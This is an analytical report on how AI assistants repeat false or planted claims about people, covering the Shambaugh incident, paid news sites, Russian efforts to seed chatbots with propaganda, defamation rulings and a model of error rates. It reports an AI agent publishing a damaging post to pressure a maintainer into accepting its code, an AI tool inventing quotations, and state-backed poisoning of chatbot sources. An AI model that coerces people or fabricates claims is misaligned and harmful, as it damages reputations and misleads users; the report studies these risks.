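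Shambaugh also feared that the human resources department at his next employer might have ChatGPT review his application, and that ChatGPT might find the post and report that he was a "prejudiced hypocrite". He repeated the scenario in his interview with WTOP. Some summaries confuse this imagined scenario with the search ranking, which he reports as something that happened. He doesn't claim that any employer rejected him or that any assistant repeated the accusation.

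The fear was reasonable, because an assistant's search could easily find a page that appears on the first page of Google results. Shambaugh thought that a human who found the post would be confused and would look into it or ask him about it, whereas an AI system might just believe it. The comments suggest that the difference is smaller than he hoped. Many human readers also accepted the first page they saw, much as the models did in the single-document experiments.

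Shambaugh had set up his own website to block AI agents, and when he tried to remove the block after the attack, he couldn't work out how. For at least a short time, an assistant might have been able to read the accusations but not his reply. Other people who block AI companies from their websites could have the same problem, because an assistant can still answer questions about them using someone else's page.

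The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that the reporters had asked an AI tool for quotations from his blog and that the tool, unable to open the page, had invented some. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An AI system therefore produced false information about Shambaugh within days of the attack, but it did not take that information from the agent's post. The invented quotation he reproduces is a warning about AI agents that he might have written himself, and it isn't hostile to him.

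It is also unclear whether the post counts as a planted source, because that depends on why it was published. In a second post, the agent claimed to have learned that blog posts create "permanent documentation of bad behavior". This suggests the first post was meant to be found, but its immediate target was Shambaugh, and the apparent aim was to make him accept the code. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent later published an apology and went on submitting code to other projects.

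The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to a later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh told WTOP that the operator also said the agent had instructions to be assertive and hold strong opinions. Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's account, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have reason to blame the software. Whether the operator ordered it makes little difference to Shambaugh's reputation, because the same page would appear in search results either way.

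Reporters around the world have since covered the incident, so a search for Shambaugh's name now probably returns many pages that explain it. Most targets of such a post wouldn't get that coverage. Shambaugh also works with software, noticed the post the next morning and had a blog where he could answer it. Someone who never searches for their own name might not find out about a post like this for years.

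### Paid stories on sites that look like local news

Some websites will publish a damaging page for money, so an attacker doesn't need an AI agent to do it. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap meat product. The researcher Christine Lepird says that such a site looks like a local newspaper and shares its template with many others (quoted in Kennedy, 2025, *Dubious UK local news websites, Russian links and cash for coverage*). Kennedy found London sites of this kind that extensively covered obscure Russian business figures, who would seem to be of little interest to local readers.

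In October 2026 the London business newspaper City AM published the second part of its investigation into these networks. In *Information wars*, Dinneen (2026) describes exchanging emails with an anonymous man who runs a site Dinneen suspected was part of such a network. The man said he gladly accepts money from oligarchs and gambling businesses to publish stories, and that "money is equally as important as truth". His emails are boastful and hard to check, but he had no obvious reason to invent this admission.

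The investigation also covers Ovik Mkrtchyan, an Uzbek financier who sued one such site, the London Post, over a story about him. The London Post didn't appear in court to defend the story, and he won more than £220,000 in damages and costs. In August, *Russian propaganda website hit with record 'pink slime' payout* (Dinneen, 2026) had put the sum at £105,000, which was presumably the damages alone.

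No one has established whether any AI assistant repeated the London Post's story about Mkrtchyan, or any other paid smear on these sites. The lawsuit was about the web page, and the award doesn't depend on what an assistant may have said. The smears are worth paying for even if no assistant repeats them, because clients can send a link to a bank, a business partner or a journalist.

But these sites could be more effective at misleading assistants than the pages about Fred Brazeal. ChatGPT dismissed those pages partly because they did not come from recognised news outlets, and a site with "London" and "Post" in its name looks more like one. These sites often cover people about whom little is written in English, so few other pages may contradict them. A network can also publish the same story on several sites, which could look like independent confirmation if the assistant doesn't detect their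 common owner. These features are reasons for concern and for a proper test, but they aren't evidence that such sites have misled an assistant.

### Real people in assistants' answers

To show that a planted page harmed someone through an assistant, an investigator would need to establish that the page was false, that the assistant found it, that the answer presented the claim as true, and that somebody acted on that answer to the person's disadvantage. The experiments with Brazeal and Quortane establish the first three for people who don't exist. Shambaugh and Mkrtchyan are real people who faced damaging pages, but no assistant is known to have used those pages in an answer.

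Three other reports from 2026 describe false answers about real people. In the clearest case, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answer falsely said in June that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) attributes this partly to a Reddit group that publishes misinformation for AI models to pick up, and partly to the system's own mistake in combining its sources. The group's running joke was about Vance's death, so the system may have added Trump's itself.

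As in Germain's contest, the many accurate pages about both men did little to prevent the false answer, probably because hardly any of them mention rabies. DuckDuckGo also relies on small, inexpensive models from other companies, and a stronger model might not have repeated the claim, since a president's death would be the main story on every news site. For the same reason, hardly anyone can have believed the answer for long.

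The second report comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in February about claims it was checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake pictures. In one case it asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Whoever wrote those articles may only have wanted clicks from human readers, so the articles may not be planted sources in the strict sense.

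In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) found that four chatbots claimed in 11 of 24 answers that internationally famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Months earlier, fact-checkers had exposed fake videos of two rock musicians criticising him. This third example is weaker evidence, because it isn't clear which pages the answers came from.

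No one named in these answers is known to have lost a job, a contract or any money because of them. As of early October 2026, there therefore seem to be no documented cases that meet all four conditions, at least among pages planted to damage a particular person. The Oregon fraud case comes close, but there a man allegedly made a flattering false claim about himself, and the victims were the women who believed him.

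A count of zero is weak evidence that such harm is rare. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading an AI answer seldom tells her about it and may not save it. Reporters found the false answers about Trump and King Charles because the subjects were famous and the claims were easy to check. Someone in Shambaugh's position would need the employer's copy of the answer, and even then, if the source page was cloaked, she would see only a harmless biography when she opened it.

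## State-linked sites and false allegations about politicians

Fact-checkers have spent years checking false stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, has falsely claimed that he and other Ukrainian officials spent Western aid on villas, yachts and a casino hotel. Several teams have tested whether AI assistants repeat these and other claims from Russian sites. In one test from 2025, a third of the answers did so, while in another only one in twenty did.

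### From an invented newspaper to an answer

Some of these stories start on websites that pose as American local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", both named by Sadeghi. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, put the number of such sites at 167 in 2024. Fringe sites then copy the stories, and some members of the US Congress have repeated the false claims about purchases.

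The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, spreads such claims in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no articles of its own. A French government agency traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that links to Pravda pages also appear in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes users add to posts on X. A claim can therefore reach an AI assistant through a site with a much better reputation than the Pravda sites.

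NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six repeated the false claim as fact. The app was never available in Ukraine, according to the company behind it, security experts and Ukrainian officials. One of the chatbots linked to three articles that were all on the same Pravda site, though a reader might have taken them for independent sources. This example covers only the last part of a claim's route to an answer, and neither NewsGuard nor Sadeghi follows one claim all the way from an invented newspaper.

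### One answer in three or one in twenty

The Truth Social question was part of NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, based on 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question 32 times in all, from Manchester and Bern. The counts of false answers in NewsGuard's audit and the shares for links come from the two teams' figures.

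| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording of prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers scored as false | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the claim |
| Share scored as false | 34% (151) | 5% (21) |
| Share linking to Pravda | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

The two teams disagree much less about links than about false answers. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no link to Pravda. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of these. In other cases, the chatbot may have relied on a different site or on its training, or it may have repeated a claim made in the question.

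Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard's leading prompts assumed that the false claim was true and asked for details. Its malicious prompts were meant to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. If the neutral prompts had produced no false answers, the other two styles would have had to produce them half the time to reach the overall rate. But when NewsGuard simply asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that they had.

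Whether a prompt is fair depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who has seen the Truth Social story may well ask why Zelenskyy banned the app, so leading questions resemble ordinary use. The malicious prompts test how easily a propagandist could misuse a chatbot, but they reveal little about what a voter would read.

How caveats are scored seems to matter less. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* breaks down the results of a 2024 NewsGuard audit. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Excluding the answers with disclaimers would lower the rate from 32% to 27%. If the 2025 answers were similar, caveats account for only a few percentage points of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard counted claims that chatbots had flagged as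 disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules classify such answers as debunks.

The tests also differed in timing, claims and chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and took five of their questions from it. By then, widely read articles called those claims false, and AI companies had had time to block the Pravda sites. When the researchers asked whether Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. Three more questions were about broad claims that the mainstream press had already debunked at length. The researchers left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, which may have done worse than the four they kept.

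Neither figure therefore estimates how often ordinary users get false answers. The 5% figure is the better guide for a neutral question about a known falsehood put to one of the four large chatbots in spring 2025. NewsGuard claims that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated" in AI outputs, but it found the chatbots citing only 92 different articles. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, whereas Alyukov and colleagues report no funding or competing interests.

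### Data voids and deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids more than to "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims so that models absorb or retrieve them. Their evidence is that the links appeared only in answers about narrow claims. Questions about three details found only in Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 links, two of NewsGuard's questions produced the other 14, and the three broad questions produced none.

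The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, also found that chatbots cite Russian state sources. According to Euronews (2025), these sources appeared most often in answers about Ukraine's military recruitment, where 40% of Grok's answers and over 28% of ChatGPT's cited at least one.

The data-void explanation accounts for the Pravda links better than it accounts for the false answers. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, so the pattern mainly reflects how one chatbot searched. Judging by the study's percentages, Gemini wrote 14 of the 21 false answers, and it never linked to Pravda. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. The researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, so some of the false answers may have been written without a search. They acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucination.

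Links to Pravda could mislead readers even when the answer did not support the false claim. Of the 30 such answers, only one identified Pravda as a disinformation site. Ten said that reports conflicted, which gives an invented story undeserved credibility.

Data voids and deliberate planting can also occur together. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of looking for gaps. That is a good argument about Pravda, but it doesn't cover the people who invent the stories. An invented purchase, like Germain's hot-dog contest, is a data void when the story first appears because little or nothing else has been written about it.

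Blocking the Pravda sites does not solve this problem. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing them but still repeated the false claims and linked to other unreliable sites instead.

### A sanctioned organisation as a source

*GEO for Geopolitics*, published in 2026 by the British think tank Demos, reports a larger test, of 3,000 answers. The researchers took 50 propaganda narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The United States and the EU have sanctioned the foundation. The lead researcher summarises the test in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), and Euronews covered it in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien).

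The team wrote prompts in English, German and French for five models: Grok 4.20, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and one from Anthropic. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The remaining 16.6% treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. For example, Mistral's model supported a false claim that Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency ventures had caused Ukraine's power shortages, and cited the foundation's supposed investigation.

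An adoption rate would include only some of the answers in the last group, because calling a false claim part of a debate differs from repeating it as fact. The middle group is even harder to interpret, since an answer can be accurate without describing its source.

It is also unclear whether the models searched the web. Miller attributes the answers to retrieval and reports that they cited the operation's content through 437 different links. So many links to obscure pages would be hard to produce from memory, which suggests that at least some of the models searched. But neither he nor Nilsson-Julien says that search was switched on for all five. OpenAI told Euronews that its model was available only to developers and has since been retired, and Mistral pointed out that the raw model differs from its finished assistant. Developers often use such models without search.

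flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but partly persuasive blog post, makes the same objection: the test can't distinguish retrieved pages from what the models remembered. The difference matters in practice. Removing the foundation's pages from search results could correct a grounded answer but not one written from training. Without knowing the search settings for each model, it would be wrong to use 16.6% as an error rate for grounded answers.

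The blog post also challenges the evidence that the operation designed its pages for AI. Miller reports that 98% of the pages his team audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. According to the blog post, a common website plugin applies this setting by default, and Demos's own website has it. Insurance Journal's copy of a Bloomberg investigation, *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), has it too. The setting is therefore no evidence of intent, but the Bloomberg investigation contains much better evidence.

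### The plans and effects of Project 2026

Baker and Bengani's report is based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. "Project 2026" was a plan for a network of imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks that would influence search engines and chatbots.

According to a Ukrainian translation of the report in Головне в Україні, a planning document for Germany called for 200,000 web pages and for editing 100 articles a month, which would be used to "train" six AI platforms every month. An outside agency can't train another company's model on demand, but it can publish pages and hope the company's crawlers or search tools pick them up. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian material on its most visited pages. The proposal's metadata dates it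 to 14 April 2026, less than two months before the country's election.

Bloomberg could verify much less. Using internet address records, its reporters confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots existed, nearly all of them at a single Russian address. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which the hosting company had recently blocked. According to Adevărul's *Războiul informațional al Kremlinului*, a Romanian account of the report, such sites copied Russian-language Wikipedia and removed inconvenient passages, such as mentions of the Soviet Union's break-up. A copy like this is harder to recognise than an invented newspaper, because most of its text is accurate. European officials and researchers consider the documents genuine, although most lack the agency's logo.

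None of this measures an effect on AI answers. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal agency report on the effort to discredit Zelenskyy with claims such as the false story that his mother had bought two flats in Dubai. According to Zaikova, who summarised Bloomberg's findings for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, the agency claimed in the leaked documents that the story had about 86 million views. That figure doesn't count chatbot answers. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so there is good reason to distrust the figure.

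The Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the election convincingly, but his win shows little about what chatbots told voters. The false answers about him that Hovhannisyan and colleagues recorded also cannot be linked to the agency's sites.

The Israeli government has also funded such work, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* An advertising firm used nearly a million dollars of the government's money to create a website for a fake American think tank. The site published a hundred reports in nine days as part of an effort to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. As with Project 2026, the aim and the volume of text are better documented than any effect on chatbots' answers.

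### Famous politicians, minor officials and private people

When a subject has extensive coverage, AI answers usually reflect the reliable pages. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every leading chatbot it tested except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. False claims about a president also attract corrections. Journalists had a reason to ask about the supposed ban, and the owner of Truth Social, Ukrainian officials and outside experts had a reason to answer.

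This protection may weaken quickly for less senior officials. Two of Alyukov and colleagues' questions concerned allegations against Zelenskyy himself, one involving Truth Social and the other an invented property purchase, and none of the 64 answers linked to Pravda. A third concerned a false story that a Ukrainian defence ministry official had stolen $46 million, and Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers. A ministry official has far fewer pages written about him than the president does, which may explain the difference, but three questions are too few to prove a pattern. The links also don't show that Copilot endorsed the story.

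Language may matter in the same way. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages than English. ISD found that language had only a limited effect, but the languages it compared included Spanish, Italian, German and French, which all have large news industries.

Being famous is much less of an advantage while a claim is new. For a president, fact-checkers may later fill the gap in coverage, though a correction published after an election is too late for voters. If a fake local newspaper accused Jane Doe, the invented former deputy mayor, of taking bribes, fact-checkers would probably not investigate, and the fake article could remain the only page on the subject.

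## Court cases over false AI answers about people

In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing certain damaging statements about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews. Some of the statements appeared on none of the linked pages and others might have come from customer reviews, but the court held Google responsible for both. An American court might treat the two kinds differently, because federal law protects companies that pass on other people's words. Lawyers disagree about whether that protection covers a summary written by a language model. Three well-known lawsuits by individuals in North America haven't settled the question, because none is about a planted page.

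### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The plaintiffs in case 26 O 869/26 were a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), when someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, searching for the name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and wrongly described the shop as known for dishonest practices. It also listed the supposed features of the scam and advised readers on how to respond.

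The first page the Overview cited was a law firm's warning about another business. The article didn't mention the plaintiffs, and no linked page connected them with that business. The model had apparently confused two companies with similar names. Models also confuse people in this way.

Google argued that it merely displays other people's information. Under earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court, a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that this rule doesn't cover Overviews, because the Overview's answer had its own wording and structure, only Google controls the AI that wrote it, and, "above all", the answer contained statements that the search results did not. They added that Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and that people can use the web well without Overviews, which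 isn't true of search engines.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges also pointed out that the Overview would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

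One of the court's arguments applies only to invented claims. The publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites, because none of them had made the accusation, so if Google had been liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. When an assistant copies an accusation from a page, the victim can at least sue the page's author, though that author may well be anonymous if the page was planted.

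But the court also barred claims that might have had a source, including one that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about the company. The judges said that under German law, whoever spreads a factual claim this damaging has to show that it is true, and that reviews by unknown users don't show that. They also held that Google had adopted the complaints as its own by rewording them. They didn't have to consider an Overview that accurately repeats a false newspaper report and names the newspaper. Their points about wording and structure might cover that too, but clear attribution would give Google a better defence.

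Google won on a few points. The court let stand a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The order is only an interim injunction, with possible fines of up to €250,000 per breach but no damages.

The plaintiffs were companies, but Jane Doe, the invented architect, could probably rely on the ruling's reasoning too, because the German right that protects a company's reputation is an extension of the right that protects an individual's. She wouldn't need to prove that Google was at fault to get an injunction, so her position would be much stronger than in the United States.

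The ruling is not final. Google said in June that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, Reuters). No decision on the appeal seems to have appeared by early October. The judgment is dated 28 May, although some news reports give 12 June (e.g. Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

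Google will probably cite a Berlin decision from four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the Berlin judges regarded Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google is only indirectly responsible. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the outcome depends on whether an answer comes across as the provider's own statement. If it does, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself.

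### Three lawsuits by individuals

Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and ChatGPT had made up the accusation rather than taken it from a web page.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled against Walters for several independent reasons. ChatGPT had warned a journalist that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon established that its accusation against Walters was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in those circumstances wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

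The court gave more weight to warnings than the Munich court did. But the facts favoured OpenAI, because the only known reader was a sceptical journalist who had the real documents. A grounded answer with links, read by an employer with no documents to check it against, would be harder to defend on that basis. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 answers its AI tools gave between August and October 2025. The answers falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He alleges that the sources cited for the accusations were also fabricated. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements are true.

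Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else had received the statements, that they had damaged him, or that Google had acted with "actual malice". American public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware only needs to describe a claim that could conceivably succeed. The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, so the decision doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

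Starbuck's history of complaints could matter for actual malice. He first alerted Google in December 2023. Two months later, an employee who had tried to help wrote to him that she had failed and had resigned. In July and August 2025, Starbuck sent two written notices to Google's legal department, and he alleges that more false accusations followed within days. A company can hardly know about a false sentence that its model has just made up, but claiming ignorance is harder after two years of complaints. Still, Adams hadn't seen the 2025 notices and didn't know which statements they covered.

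Some of the other evidence is weak. Starbuck says he got an answer from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't treat the chatbot as unreliable everywhere else and then rely on this number. The objection is fair, because chatbots can easily invent statistics about their own use. The complaint also mentions two unnamed people who approached Starbuck about answers they had received from the tools. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's view that Starbuck deliberately misused the tools to provoke the false answers. Both sides can now demand documents from each other, which may reveal how many other people saw the accusations and whether any web page was the source.

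The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had clearer evidence of harm. An AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled one of his concerts. It later apologised publicly. MacIsaac traced the mistake to articles about another man with the same surname. The articles were not planted, and they may have been entirely accurate about the other man. Nobody has yet documented anyone acting against a person because of a false AI answer based on a page planted to damage that person.

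MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that he claimed Google was liable for "foreseeable republication", meaning that the original speaker is responsible for harm when other people predictably repeat a statement. No court will rule on that claim because he ended the suit on 29 July. Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* gives no reason, and neither side immediately responded to requests for comment. They may have settled, or he may have decided that the suit wasn't worth the cost.

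### Section 230 and rewritten pages

Under ordinary defamation law, someone who repeats a false accusation can be liable for it even if they attribute it accurately. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law from 1996, makes an exception for online services by barring courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people in the United States generally can't sue Google over a defamatory page in its list of links.

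Section 230 does not protect a service for content it helped create, because the law counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When a model makes up an embezzlement charge, there is no other provider, so Section 230 seems to offer no protection. Google did not include it among its three grounds for dismissing the Starbuck case. It is less clear whether Section 230 applies when the accusation comes from a real page and the assistant rewrites it.

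The argument for protecting AI companies under Section 230 starts with search snippets. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a Google result that showed a man's name beside words about a sexual offence against a child. The words came from an unrelated case in the same legal document. The court held that Section 230 protected Google even though its software had selected and shortened the text. An AI company can argue that an accurate summary also just passes on what a page says, in different words. American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a planted page falsely accuses Jane Doe of fraud and an assistant repeats exactly that, the accusation comes entirely from the page, and she could still sue whoever wrote it. Holding the assistant's operator liable might also lead it to suppress true accusations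 against powerful people, since checking each one would be expensive.

The argument against protection is that a summary is in the model's words, unlike a snippet, which quotes the author. The model also determines which accusation appears, what is left out and how certain the summary sounds. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a panel discussion about Starbuck's case, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-host discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. A ruling on AI-generated advertisements supports the same argument. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court in the *Bouck* case allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But that was also an early ruling that assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow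 it.

The argument for protection seems reasonable for a quotation and weak for a summary that adds or removes something important. Suppose a column jokes that Jane Doe takes bribes in the form of camels. If an assistant leaves out the camels and the humour label and writes that she takes bribes, the defamatory meaning comes mostly from the rewriting. An assistant that closely copies a planted accusation and attributes it to the page it came from would have a much stronger case for protection. But the harm to Jane Doe could be just as great, and she might be able to sue only an author she can't identify.

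Google's public statements would help it under this law, though they didn't help in Munich. Google told The Decoder that Overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). If an American court accepted that description, Google would come closer to protection for claims it repeated, but not for those it invented.

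Even without Section 230 immunity, a plaintiff in the United States usually has to prove fault. A private person like Jane Doe would generally need to show at least negligence, and the assistant's operator could reply that it had relied on a page that looked reputable. That reply would be less convincing once she had told the operator that the page was false. The source of a claim can therefore affect both immunity and fault.

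### Accuracy under European data protection law

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering what they use the data for. The duty applies whether a company invented a claim or copied it. But the GDPR protects only people, so the Munich court couldn't use it for the publishers.

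The purpose matters for outdated facts, such as Jane Doe's dropped theft charge. Exemptions for journalism usually allow the newspaper to keep its 2023 report online, but using that report in 2026 to tell someone who she is serves a different purpose. An answer that she faces a charge would be inaccurate for that purpose. If the assistant wrote only that police charged her in 2023, she would have to argue that an incomplete statement also breaches the duty, which is less certain.

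The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). Some of the people in that case wanted Google to remove links to reports about early stages of criminal proceedings against them. The court held that even where a search engine may keep such links, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, and must do so no later than when the person asks. Pages about the outcome should therefore come first. The same principle would suit AI answers well, but no court seems to have applied it to them yet. It would need some adjustment for Jane Doe, because no page reports that prosecutors dropped her case. She would have to send the company the prosecutor's letter, and the company would need a way to use it.

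The duty to take "every reasonable step" does not guarantee that every answer will be correct, and a company will say that it can't check the whole web in advance. The right to have data erased also does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A request that identifies the false statement and includes proof is therefore much stronger than a general complaint that the assistant is unreliable.

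### Correcting the page, the search index and the answer

Someone who finds a false AI answer about themselves should save the question, the date, the full text and the linked pages before asking for any changes, because the next answer may be different. In the Munich case, Google disputed that the Overviews had ever appeared. The publishers persuaded the court with a printout of the whole first page of search results and emails that had the Overviews attached.

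If the answer comes from a false or outdated page, it is best to contact the publisher first, since a correction there also helps people who read the page directly. For an old arrest report, adding a dated note at the top about the outcome is often better than deleting the article. The note gives search engines and assistants the missing fact, whereas deletion may leave copies on other sites as the only sources.

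The next place to ask is the search engine, because it may keep an old copy after the page has changed. A person can ask it to visit the page again or, in Europe, to stop showing the link in searches for their name. That doesn't take the page offline or bind other search engines. Assistants from different companies may use different indexes, so a person may have to make the same request several times.

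The company that runs the assistant also needs to know about the answer itself. The Munich publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar Overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews improved and even included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. But the court found that the original claims could return, because the answers vary and Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty for breaking it.

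Removing one link may not remove the answer, because other pages may repeat the claim, the assistant may have a stored copy, or the model may have learned it in training. Some assistants kept citing Liu and colleagues' planted posts after they were deleted. In the cases of the Munich publishers and MacIsaac, there was apparently no false page to remove. The law firm's warning in the publishers' case was about another business, and the articles in MacIsaac's case were about another man, so only Google could correct the errors in its Overviews.

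## When searching the web makes false answers about people more common

Whether searching the web makes false answers about a person more common depends mainly on how often the model would be wrong without searching, how often the search returns a bad page, and how often the model relies on that page. AI models gave no substantive information about Fred Brazeal, an invented person, until two assistants found and mentioned accusations that Reboot Online had planted. Searching probably makes false answers about Anne Hidalgo less common, because a model trained before she left office would still call her the mayor of Paris, and a search would correct that.

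### Comparing a closed-book answer, a grounded answer and abstention

Let w be the share of questions about a person that a model answers falsely without searching. Let p be the chance that a search returns a bad page, meaning one with a false or outdated claim on the point in question. Let d be the adoption rate. Models also misread good pages, so let r be the rate of false answers when the pages are sound.

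Suppose that a model which resists a bad page falls back on whatever it would have said without searching. A bad page then leads to a false answer with probability d + (1 − d)w, because the model either adopts the claim or rejects it and may still make its own mistake. Over all searches, the rate of false answers is:

grounded rate = p[d + (1 − d)w] + (1 − p)r

The table applies this to two cases. All the inputs are invented.

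| | Obscure person | Well-known person with recent changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w, false without searching | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| p, chance of a bad page | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| d, adoption rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| r, false with sound pages | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grounded rate of false answers | 26% | 4% |
| Break-even p | 4% | 33% |

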